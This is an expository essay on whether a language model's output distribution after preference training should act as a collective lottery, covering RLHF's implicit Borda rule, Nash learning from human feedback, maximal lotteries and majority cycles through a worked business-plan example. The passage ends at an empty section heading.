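# Whether a language model's output distribution should act as a collective lottery over responses

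## From pairwise preferences to a distribution over answers

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. In the formal version in *RLHF and IIA* (2023), the next-token probabilities also give each complete message a probability, so drawing one token at a time is equivalent to drawing a whole message from the distribution over messages. The model's policy is its probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. Each user receives one draw from it, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

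After the first round of training, developers adjust the policy, largely using people's judgments of sample answers. People disagree about which answers are good, but the training has to produce a single policy. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, deals with this kind of problem. Most voting rules select a winner, but some assign probabilities to the options and pick the winner at random. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) aims for a policy that works like these random rules. When majority preferences form a cycle, so that most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the model is meant to vary its answers, with probabilities that follow from people's preferences. It is not obvious that an assistant should behave this way.

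### Pairwise preferences and the majority cycle

Preference data usually consists of comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats these marks as samples of $P(y \succ y')$, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for that prompt. This probability is the pairwise preference. Most of the methods in the survey use no other input from people, so they have no information about how strongly anyone feels.

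Suppose a user asks "Is my business plan any good?" and the model can answer in three ways: a blunt verdict (A), a detailed critique (B) or encouraging advice on next steps (C). In practice each of these stands for a great many wordings, but here each counts as one response. The population has three groups:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | B | C |
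| 40% | B | C | A |
| 35% | C | A | B |

The shares are invented for illustration. The 25% and 35% groups place A above B, so A has a 60% majority over B. The 25% and 40% groups place B above C, so B has a 65% majority over C. The 40% and 35% groups place C above A, so C has a 75% majority over A.

These three results form a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and this population has none because every response loses to another. Each individual's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined.

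Voting rules that must name one winner can pick different winners from such a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three well-known rules disagree on the winner. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, ranks A first; ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, ranks B first; and the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, ranks C first.

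### What a single reward does with the cycle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on comparisons, also has to cut the circle, although its designers did not set out to build a voting rule. The first step is to fit a reward model, which gives every response a single score $r(y)$. The usual fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

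$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The next step is to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting policy.

Scores cannot represent a cycle of majority preferences. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, whatever people say about A and C, so the fitted scores must contradict at least one majority. Halpern and colleagues state a theorem that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. Here, a response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate. If annotators see all pairs of business-plan answers equally often, the Borda scores are 0.45 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.53 for C, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a half.

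Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same shares gives rewards of about −0.20 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.13 for C. The model then predicts that 57% of people prefer B to A, but the true figure is 40%. It also predicts that a small majority prefers C to B, but 65% prefer B.

The effect of these scores on the policy depends on how strongly training optimises for them. In the idealised case, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales, where $\beta$ measures the strength of optimisation. If the model starts with equal probabilities for the three answers, then at $\beta = 10$ it gives A 2% of the time, B 33% and C 65%. At $\beta = 100$ it gives C 99.9% of the time. With full optimisation the policy becomes deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same response to a prompt. Here that response is C, the encouraging advice, although about two thirds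 of the population would prefer the detailed critique.

The choice of C also depends on which candidates the annotators happened to compare, because Borda scores change with the mix of candidates. In the same population, B gets the highest reward if half of the sampled candidates are versions of C and a quarter each are versions of A and B. If 70% are versions of B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, A gets the highest reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NLHF, makes the general point that a reward is an implicit comparison with whatever else was in the data, whereas the share of people who prefer one particular response to another doesn't depend on how the pair was chosen. The paper adds that with limited data, a learned estimate of that share will still be better for some pairs than for others.

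Before fitting the model, many developers replace the share of people who preferred each response in a pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the implicit rule into Copeland's, which counts how many pairwise contests each response wins. In the business plan example, Copeland's rule ties all the answers, since each wins one contest and loses one.

### The maximal lottery

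Another option is to leave the cycle unbroken and return a distribution. A probabilistic social choice rule maps a population's preferences to probabilities over the options. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a language model after preference training already fits this description, since its training takes in preferences and produces a distribution over responses for each prompt. In their view, the developer should pick a rule with good properties and then train the model's distribution toward what that rule returns.

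There are many such rules; random dictatorship, for instance, draws one person at random and gives that person's first choice. The rule that matters for NLHF is the maximal lottery, which Halpern and colleagues trace to Germain Kreweras and to Peter Fishburn, who developed it systematically. It extends majority comparison from single responses to distributions. Take two distributions, $p$ and $q$, draw one response from each, and ask which of the two responses people prefer. The margin between two responses is

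$$M(y, y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y),$$

so the margin of A over B in the example is 60% minus 40%, or 0.20. A distribution $p$ is a maximal lottery if its expected margin is zero or more against every distribution $q$, which means that no other distribution beats it in expected pairwise majority. An equivalent definition is the maximin formula:

$$p^* \in \arg\max_{p} \, \min_{q} \, \sum_{y, y'} p(y)\, q(y')\, M(y, y')$$

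The formula first identifies the rival $q$ that does best against each candidate $p$, then selects the $p$ that does best against its strongest rival. The result can never be better than zero, because a rival can always copy $p$ and tie. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some $p$ reaches zero, so a maximal lottery always exists, even when the pairwise preferences form a cycle.

For the business plan the maximal lottery gives A with probability 0.3, B with 0.5 and C with 0.2. It is a mixed policy, meaning one that gives two or more responses with positive probability. Checking it takes three lines. Each line sets the lottery against a model that always gives one answer and adds up the share of people who prefer what the lottery gives, with a half wherever both sides give the same answer:

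- Against A: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.50
- Against B: 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.18 + 0.25 + 0.07 = 0.50
- Against C: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.075 + 0.325 + 0.10 = 0.50

The lottery ties with every response. Any rival policy is a weighted average of the three, so it ties with every rival policy too.

The margins determine the probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the three answers. To tie with A, the lottery must lose as much when it gives B (a margin of 0.20) as it gains when it gives C (a margin of 0.50), so $0.20b = 0.50c$. To tie with B, it needs $0.20a = 0.30c$. Since the probabilities sum to one, $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$. This is the only maximal lottery in the example. Every distribution ties against this mixture of all three answers, so a distribution that beat one answer would have to lose to another and would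 not be maximal.

Other policies do leave an opening. The table gives the expected share of people who prefer each policy's answer to a fixed alternative.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Always B | 40% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Always C | 75% | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| One third each | 55% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| A 0.3, B 0.5, C 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

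Machine learning researchers came to the same object by studying systems that learn from comparisons, and they use other names for it. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) calls it a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that beats or ties every policy under consideration. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the term "Minimax Winner".

### The objective of Nash learning from human feedback

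NLHF drops the reward model. Munos and colleagues train a preference model instead, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer one to the other. Because it looks at both responses together, it can represent a cycle. They then define the preference between two policies, $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, as the probability that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to a response from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The goal of training is

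$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \, \min_{\pi'} \, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This sets up a game between two policies in which one side's payoff is the share of people who prefer its answers and the other side's payoff is the remainder. When both sides play $\pi^*$, neither can gain by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. NLHF aims to find $\pi^*$. In practice, the model generates one answer and a second policy generates another, and the preference model's comparison of the two serves as the training signal. The second policy is an earlier or blended version of the same model or, in the simplest case, the model itself.

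This formula resembles the maximin formula above, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the two coincide. If everyone has a strict preference, the margin is $M(y, y') = 2P(y \succ y') - 1$. Doubling all the payoffs in a game and subtracting one from each doesn't change the best strategies, so the policy that solves NLHF's problem also solves the maximal lottery's.

Indifference complicates this a little. If some people do not care which of two responses they get, the share who prefer the first and the share who prefer the second no longer sum to one, and the simple relation fails. The repair in the proof is to count each indifferent person as half a supporter of each side, so that the payoff becomes

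$$P(y \succ y') + \tfrac{1}{2} P(y \sim y'),$$

where $y \sim y'$ stands for indifference. Suppose 30% prefer the first response, 20% prefer the second and 50% do not mind. The first then gets 0.55, and twice 0.55 minus one is 0.10, which is exactly the margin of 30% over 20%. Real data seldom record indifference, since annotators usually have to pick something. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this does no harm if indifferent annotators pick at random, because half of them then end up on each side without anyone having to count them. If annotators tend to pick whichever answer comes first on the screen, the assumption fails, and the authors recommend shuffling the order.

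Halpern and colleagues state the equivalence only for a fixed prompt, a finite set of candidate responses and no penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In practice, developers run NLHF with this penalty, called regularisation, which shifts the equilibrium toward the reference policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore uses the term "regularized von Neumann winner". Without the penalty, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also notes, the Nash policy is the maximal lottery, and it wins at least half the time against any other policy.

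Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed on a small scale that training can produce such a mixture. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour out of red, blue and green. The training data were 2,048 synthetic comparisons from a population of three equal groups whose rankings formed a cycle. The model trained with RLHF always named one colour, in this case green. The model trained with the self-play method from *A Minimaximalist Approach* named each colour about a third of the time, as the theory predicts.

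I would not lean on this result very hard.

With three equal groups the equilibrium is an even split, but two features of the training push toward an even split anyway: the bonus for varied output was raised, and a tenth of each training batch was an even sample of the three colours. These features did not fully determine the output, because in another run, where 60% of the population ranked blue first, the same method named blue almost every time. A cycle with unequal margins, such as the one in the business-plan example, would have been a better test, because the model would have had to learn the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 rather than just spread its answers out.

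### The claim under debate

Munos and colleagues defend the mixture with an example of a population made up of three types. One type prefers the second of three responses to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and the last prefers the third to the second. Each is indifferent about the remaining pairs. RLHF always gives the first response if the first type is slightly rarer than the other two, and always gives the second if that type is slightly more common. The equilibrium policy gives each response a probability close to one third, and these probabilities change only a little as the population does. They believe this is "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences" than a single fixed response.

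The claim is that, for a given prompt and population, the population collectively chooses a distribution over responses, not a single response. On this view, the right answer to "Is my business plan any good?" is A with probability 0.3, B with 0.5 and C with 0.2, and a model does what the population's preferences require when it draws with those probabilities. The blunt verdict that a particular user receives is one outcome of that draw. Nobody can defend it by saying that people prefer it to the alternatives, since 75% would rather have had C.

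This claim is often accompanied by a weaker one, that varied output is pleasant or useful. Conitzer and colleagues separate the two when they suggest treating distributions over responses as the options for collective choice. They mention creativity as one reason for a model to vary its answers, and fairness and representativeness as another. Halpern and colleagues likewise observe that sampling from a mixture of policies counters the tendency to repeat a few high-reward responses, which can be valuable in creative work. A writer who asks for ten opening lines has good reason to want ten different ones, but that reason does not depend on what majorities think or determine how often each line should appear.

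The stronger claim also specifies how often a model should give each answer. A model that gives A, B and C a third of the time each is more varied than the maximal lottery, yet it loses to a model that always gives C, by 53.3% to 46.7%. The half-optimised RLHF policy from earlier (A 2%, B 33%, C 65%) also varies its answers, but its proportions depend on the starting policy, the fitted rewards and how strongly it was optimised, and about 59% of people would prefer a model that always gave B. When a Condorcet winner exists, the two claims conflict, because the maximal lottery gives that response every time, even if users might enjoy a change.

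## When the equilibrium policy is mixed, and what its probabilities measure

A model at the NLHF equilibrium varies its answers on only some prompts. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assume that no two responses tie and that the penalty for leaving the reference policy is negligible. Under these assumptions, they show that the equilibrium policy is deterministic if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. Otherwise, it assigns positive probability to at least three responses.

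### One response or at least three

The proof uses the definition of an equilibrium policy as one that no other policy beats. Suppose a response $y^*$ is the Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives $y^*$ ties when the other policy also gives $y^*$, and a majority prefers its answer when the other policy gives anything else. It therefore beats every policy except an exact copy of itself, so always giving $y^*$ is the only equilibrium.

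Conversely, suppose that always giving some response $y$ is an equilibrium. Then no other response beats $y$. Since there are no ties, $y$ beats every other response, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

A mixture of exactly two responses can't be an equilibrium either. A majority prefers one of the two, and a rival policy that always gives that response ties when the mixture gives it too and wins otherwise. The same argument rules out any mixture in which one response beats all the others. Every equilibrium mixture must therefore contain a majority cycle, which requires at least three responses.

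Suppose a question has only two sensible answers and 51% of people prefer the first. The equilibrium policy gives the first answer every time. If the share drops to 49%, it gives the second every time. At exactly 50%, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use. Liu and colleagues describe the mixed equilibrium as a way of preserving minority preferences, but here the answer preferred by a 49% minority is never given. Mixing comes from a cycle in the majority preferences, not from the size of a minority.

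A cycle among responses does not always make the equilibrium policy mixed. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but between 51% and 53% of people prefer a fourth response to each of them, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. Whether the policy is mixed depends on whether there is a cycle in what social choice theorists call the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy only gives responses from this set, but it need not use all of them. In another of their examples, the Smith set has four members, and the only equilibrium gives three of them a third of the time each. The fourth gets probability zero, although two thirds of people prefer it to one of the three that the policy uses.

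The colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues covers both cases of the theorem. In the population without a cycle, 40% rank red first, green second and blue last, while 60% rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has the highest Borda score. The RLHF model, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), therefore named red almost every time. When the researchers took green off the list, the PPO model switched to blue, although nobody's ranking of red against blue had changed. The self-play model named blue both with and without green on the list.

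### How often there is a Condorcet winner

The collective lottery matters in practice only if more than a few prompts lack a Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues argue that almost all do. They use the Luce model, in which each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. Each person ranks the responses by picking a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picking each next choice from the remaining responses in the same way. With equal weights, all rankings are equally likely.

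Let $m$ people each rank $n$ responses independently, with weights that stay between two fixed positive bounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the probability of a Condorcet winner then shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half of $m$, rounded up. With three people this is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. With a large number of people it is close to $1/n$. The probability still goes to zero if some people have arbitrary rankings, provided that more than half follow the model.

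The proven upper bound is very loose. For three people and equal weights, it drops below 1 only when there are more than roughly $10^{30}$ responses. At realistic sizes, the evidence is a simulation with three to six people and 100 to 400 responses, which closely matched the predicted rate. All responses in the simulation had equal weight except one, which had at most 1.65 times the weight of the others. Real candidate answers differ in quality by much more than this.

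The bigger difficulty is that the theorem fixes the number of people and lets the number of responses grow. Under the Luce model, the share of a very large population that prefers response $i$ to response $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with $\lambda_i = e^{r(i)}$. Such a population has no majority cycles, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem come from sampling a small panel. Suppose one response has weight 2 and every other response has weight 1, so two thirds of the population prefer it to any given rival. In a panel of three people, it beats each rival with probability 20/27, or 74%, and with enough rivals one of them will beat it. In a panel of 1,001 people, it would almost certainly beat all of a million rivals.

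Liu and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that a developer has finitely many labellers and a practically unlimited supply of responses. They leave open what happens when both numbers grow. But a developer collects comparisons to learn about the people the labellers represent, and the theorem gives no reason to expect cycles among those people. If populations do have cycles, the cause must be something the Luce model leaves out, such as groups with systematically different rankings, as in the business-plan example.

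A simulation in the same paper is more informative about populations. Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, with every combination of shares equally likely. About 6% of the combinations produced a cycle. The business-plan population is among that 6%, and in the other 94% the equilibrium policy would always give the same answer. The figures are similar if each person's ranking is instead drawn at random from the six, with a cycle probability of 1/18 (5.6%) for a panel of three people and about 8.8% for a very large panel. These figures don't describe actual preferences, but they show that with few responses, cycles are uncommon even when people's rankings have no common tendency.

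### Paraphrases and clones

Which figure is relevant depends on what counts as a response. A language model chooses among an astronomical number of strings, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues concede that no single string is likely to beat all the others. Their example is a request for a summary of the French Revolution. Many good summaries could form a Smith set, and they regard any answer from that set as adequate. This is reasonable, but it doesn't support a lottery with particular probabilities. All three business-plan answers are in the Smith set, so a model that always gave C would also be adequate by this standard.

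Most strings are also near-copies of other strings. For example, changing a few words of the detailed critique B gives B′. Everyone ranks B and B′ the same way against any other response, such as the blunt verdict, so the two are adjacent in every ranking. Social choice theorists call such options clones.

Adding a clone of one response does not change the probabilities a maximal lottery gives the others. In the business-plan example, adding B′, a rewording of critique B, leaves A at 0.3 and C at 0.2, and the two critiques together get 0.5. If 55% of people prefer B to B′, B gets the whole 0.5. Ten thousand rewordings would still get 0.5 in total. Under RLHF, by contrast, extra versions of an answer in the training data can change which answer gets the highest reward.

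However, clones weaken the case for frequent mixtures. In the Luce model with equal weights and a thousand responses, two particular responses are neighbours in a person's ranking with probability 0.2%, whereas paraphrases are neighbours in almost everyone's ranking. Adding paraphrases increases $n$ without adding any disagreement about substance.

They can also produce a mixture that no user would notice. Suppose most people preferred a detailed critique to both other kinds of answer, but the three best wordings of it formed a majority cycle. No string would be a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy would vary its wording, yet every user would get a detailed critique. For the content of the answers, the relevant count is the number of groups of responses that people rank differently. If there are three such groups, the 6% simulation is a better guide than the limit for infinitely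 many strings.

It isn't always clear which responses belong in the same group. Two versions of a critique that differ only in whether the opening is warm or cold are clones only if nobody would rank another answer between them. Some people might well prefer the warm critique to encouraging advice, and the advice to the cold critique.

Counting cycles in real comparisons would be better evidence than any of these models. Liu and colleagues support the claim that cycles occur in real data by citing a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard, but its example comes from a large electorate, not from people rating a model's answers. Finding a cycle in preference data takes many judgments of the same pairs. The narrowest majority in the business-plan example is 60 to 40, and about 100 people would have to compare A with B to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence. If each pair of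 freshly generated responses is judged only once, researchers can find a cycle only by using a preference model that pools similar prompts and answers, and the result then depends on how well the model pools them.

### What the probabilities measure

The tie conditions that gave 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the business plan turn into a simple rule for any cycle of three responses. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the conditions are $p_B \, M(A,B) = p_C \, M(C,A)$ and $p_A \, M(A,B) = p_C \, M(B,C)$. Together they give

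$$p_A : p_B : p_C = M(B,C) : M(C,A) : M(A,B).$$

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the business plan the margins are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. They happen to sum to one, so they are also the probabilities.

The same rule gives an odd result in the three-type population that Munos and colleagues use to defend NLHF. Only one type has a preference between the first and second responses, and that is its only preference, so the margin between the two equals that type's share of the population. The equilibrium probability of the third response therefore equals the share of people who have no opinion about it.

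In the business-plan population, with its three groups, the rule also means that each answer's probability is one minus twice the share of people who rank it second. For example, the 40% group ranks C second. Everyone outside that group places A above B, so the margin between A and B is 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.20, which is also the probability of C.

| Answer | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last | Probability |
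|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt verdict) | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0.3 |
| B (detailed critique) | 40% | 25% | 35% | 0.5 |
| C (encouraging advice) | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.2 |

C does better than A on every direct measure of support. More people rank it first, fewer rank it last, and 75% prefer it to A. The lottery still gives A more often than C. Because C beats A so heavily, a small probability of C is enough to stop a rival that always gives A from beating the lottery, and a larger one would let a rival that always gives B beat it. The probabilities measure how much of each answer the lottery needs to stay unbeaten, rather than how many people want that answer.

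The probabilities can also respond strangely when opinions change. Suppose 5% of the population move only B, from last to first, so their ranking changes from C, A, B to B, C, A. The shares are now 25%, 45% and 30%, and the lottery gives A with probability 0.4, B with 0.5 and C with 0.1. B's probability is unchanged, while A's has risen by 0.1, although the people who changed their minds used to rank A second and now rank it last.

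### Where the equilibrium is smooth and where it jumps

Munos and colleagues claim that the equilibrium moves smoothly with the population when the three types are split nearly evenly, and they are correct. The claim also holds for every other mix they consider in their example, because each one produces a cycle or, at the very edge, a tie.

The probabilities also change smoothly inside the cyclic region of the business-plan example. When one percentage point of the population changes groups, no probability changes by more than 0.02. At the edge of the region, the change is not smooth. In the table below, the group that ranks the answers B, C, A grows, mostly with people from the group that ranks them C, A, B.

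| Share ranking A, B, C | Share ranking B, C, A | Share ranking C, A, B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 26% | 45% | 29% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 26% | 49% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 26% | 51% | 23% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Once the growing group passes half the population, B has a majority over A as well as C, so it is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. Between the last two rows, only 2% of people change their ranking, yet the probability of B rises from 0.48 to 1 and the probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0. Just before the jump, A is the most likely answer, although 49% of people rank it last. When the group is exactly half, A and B tie, and every mixture of these two that gives B at least 48% of the time is an equilibrium.

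NLHF therefore moves sudden changes rather than removing them. RLHF switches between responses wherever two are nearly tied for the highest reward, including when the population is evenly divided around a cycle. The unregularised NLHF policy can jump where a majority preference is about to reverse. With only two responses, it jumps at 50% and never changes gradually. Regularisation turns the jump into a steep slope.

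### Payoffs other than the share of preferences

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace NLHF's payoff, the share $t$ of people who prefer a policy's answers, with a function $\Psi(t)$ and work out which functions preserve the results above. This matters in practice because a developer never has the true shares, only a preference model's estimates of them. Shi and colleagues treat the model's errors as one such function.

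To guarantee that the solution gives the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, the payoff only has to be lower for every share below one half than for an even split, and no lower for any share above one half. It doesn't have to rise with the size of the majority.

Keeping the solution mixed when there is no Condorcet winner takes a further condition. If $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, the requirement is

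$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \ge 2\,\Psi(1/2) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In words, winning a comparison must gain at least as much as losing it by the same margin costs.

Adding a fourth answer, D, to the business-plan example shows what can happen otherwise. D is a polite refusal to judge the plan. In each group, 49% rank it first and 51% rank it last, so it loses to each of A, B and C by 49 to 51. With NLHF's own payoff, D gets probability zero, although it is the first choice of almost half the population. If losses still count in full but a majority of any size gets only the payoff of an even split, the only solution is to give D every time, even though it loses to every alternative. D never falls more than one percentage point short of a half, whereas even the best mixture of A, B and C falls 4.8 points short against its strongest opponent.

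If the payoff isn't continuous at one half, the condition is no longer necessary. Shi and colleagues consider a payoff with one fixed value for any majority, another for a tie and a lower one for any minority. They show that it still leads to a mixture whenever there is no Condorcet winner, even if losses weigh more than wins.

To guarantee that the solution also stays inside the Smith set, gains and losses must balance exactly, so that the inequality above becomes an equality. Many payoffs meet this condition, and they lead to different lotteries. For the original three answers, the margin rule gives the following results once each margin is replaced by the corresponding payoff:

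| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who prefer the answer (NLHF) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$ | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Only which side has the majority | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cube of the margin | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

Under all four payoffs, the equilibrium policy always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, and it mixes A, B and C in this population. Someone who only wants varied answers when there is no Condorcet winner has no reason to insist on 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Those numbers depend on counting each person's preference once and adding up the shares. A developer also can't choose the numbers first and then look for a payoff that produces them, since Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff guarantees a match with a chosen target distribution in general.

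The same contrast applies to errors in the preference model. If the model correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in every pair, and rates a response against itself at one half, the solution still gives the Condorcet winner wherever one exists. The probabilities in a mixture are much more sensitive to errors. Suppose the model puts A's majority over B at 55% instead of 60% and estimates the other two pairs correctly. The margin between A and B falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the probability of C falls from 0.20 to 0.11, even though the error did not involve C.

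## Whether an assistant has any reason to play a mixed strategy

The usual argument for a mixed policy relies on its being an equilibrium. For a prompt without a Condorcet winner, it has four steps:

- People's pairwise preferences should decide how the model answers.
- A policy is defective if people would, on average, more often prefer another policy's answers.
- Only the equilibrium policy, which is mixed, is free of this defect.
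- The model should therefore draw its answers with the equilibrium probabilities.

The opening step assumes a lot in the business-plan case, because whether a plan is any good is partly a matter of fact. If the plan is hopeless, encouragement isn't a good answer just because it is popular. The step is more plausible if A, B and C are all accurate and differ only in tone and detail, so suppose that they do. The claim about the equilibrium policy is then arithmetic, since every policy except A 0.3, B 0.5, C 0.2 loses to some fixed answer. But the claim that losing such a comparison is a defect still needs defending.

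Randomising improves the worst case. The best fixed response, B, wins only 40% of comparisons against A, while the lottery ties with every policy at 50%. But the lottery also ties with always giving B, so a developer who replaces B with the lottery doesn't give people answers they prefer on the whole, and gains only a policy that no longer loses to A.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove in *Lecture 14*, a set of course notes, that in any mixed equilibrium, every action in a player's mixture is a best response to what the other players do. When the others play their equilibrium strategies, the player therefore does equally well with any of these actions and has no reason of its own to mix them in the equilibrium proportions.

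### The missing opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock will soon face an opponent who always shows paper. Mixing keeps the opponent from predicting the next move. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* attributes this concealment explanation of mixing to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and models players who differ in how likely they think the opponent is to find out their strategy. In the model's equilibria, almost every such player strictly prefers its choice, but that preference depends on having an opponent.

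A deployed assistant has no reason to play a mixed strategy, because the user with the business plan isn't trying to learn the model's policy and produce an answer that beats it. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2015) distinguishes decision problems from games. Whether to stay at home when it may rain and you have no umbrella is a decision problem, while whether to speed when the police may be patrolling is a game, because the police are rational opponents. Tsebelis warns against treating games as decision problems. The equilibrium argument seems to make the reverse mistake, treating a decision about how to answer users as a game. NLHF does have a second player during training, but that player is a device for finding the policy and is absent when the model answers users.

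A defender of the lottery can reply that the rival policy can be a proposal rather than an opponent. If the model always gives B, someone can object that 60% of people would rather have A, and nobody can raise an objection of this form against the lottery. I think this is a better argument than the one from unpredictability, because it requires only that the developer be able to justify the policy to the people whose preferences it is supposed to follow. Still, the objection to B is weaker than it sounds, because an even larger majority, 75%, would rather have C than A.

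Rubinstein (1991) argues in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan together with the considerations that support it. On this reading, a developer could use the numbers 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to consider how the three answers counterbalance each other in deciding what to do, and still choose to give one answer every time.

### Leaderboards

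Some assistants do face opponents. On head-to-head leaderboards, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Suppose a developer's model always gives B. A competitor can learn this by querying it many times, then train a model that always gives A, which will win 60% of their comparisons on this prompt. If the developer's model samples from the lottery instead, the competitor can learn the probabilities but can't predict the next draw, so it can't win more than 50% on average.

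The lottery is the safe choice here, but often not the best one. If the other models on the leaderboard always give C, as a fully optimised RLHF model would, then always giving B wins 65% of the time. If half of them give B and half give C, always giving B still wins 57.5%. A model's rank depends on its average result against the models actually on the leaderboard, so a developer who knows what those models do should pick the response that does best against them. The lottery becomes attractive when competitors adapt faster than the developer can. Even then, it helps the developer hold its place in the ranking, which is no reason for the person asking about the business plan to want a random answer.

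### Other readings of a mixed strategy

Game theorists have long questioned what a mixed strategy represents, and Osborne and Rubinstein discuss several interpretations. The most literal is that the player deliberately uses a random device, as poker players do when they bluff and tax authorities do when they choose whom to audit. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a player who does this usually wants to influence others. A tax authority, for example, wants taxpayers to know that it audits at random.

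An assistant could have a similar motive, because users might prepare their plans more carefully if they knew that three reviews in ten would be a blunt verdict. The right frequency would then depend on how users respond to that prospect, not on the margins between A, B and C, so this motive doesn't support the equilibrium probabilities.

On another interpretation of mixed strategies, players act on private information that doesn't affect their payoffs, so their choices only look random to others. This describes a language model reasonably well, since the response it samples depends on the output of a random number generator. But Osborne and Rubinstein object that people usually give reasons for their choices, and that behaviour that depends on irrelevant factors is fragile. In their example, a manager's decisions depend on what the manager eats for breakfast, so a change in the price of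 eggs could upset the equilibrium.

In another reading of a mixed strategy, each player takes a single action, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. An assistant that always gave B would fit this reading, so the reading gives no reason to randomise.

The interpretation of mixed strategies that best fits an assistant treats the probabilities as shares of a population. Osborne and Rubinstein describe games between players drawn from large populations, in which each probability is the share of a population that takes a given action. Laslier (2000), in *Interpretation of electoral mixed strategies*, applies a similar idea to elections. A party campaigns on a platform that mixes several alternatives, and each voter identifies the party with one of them. The number of voters who choose each alternative is proportional to its weight in the platform. An assistant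 with millions of users looks similar, since 30% of them might receive response A, 50% B and 20% C.

This picture doesn't require a random draw. The developer could divide users by account number and always give the same answer to the same person. The picture also doesn't explain why anyone should bring about the state it describes. As Osborne and Rubinstein note for populations of this kind, a full account has to specify what keeps the population in that state rather than another.

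### The urn process

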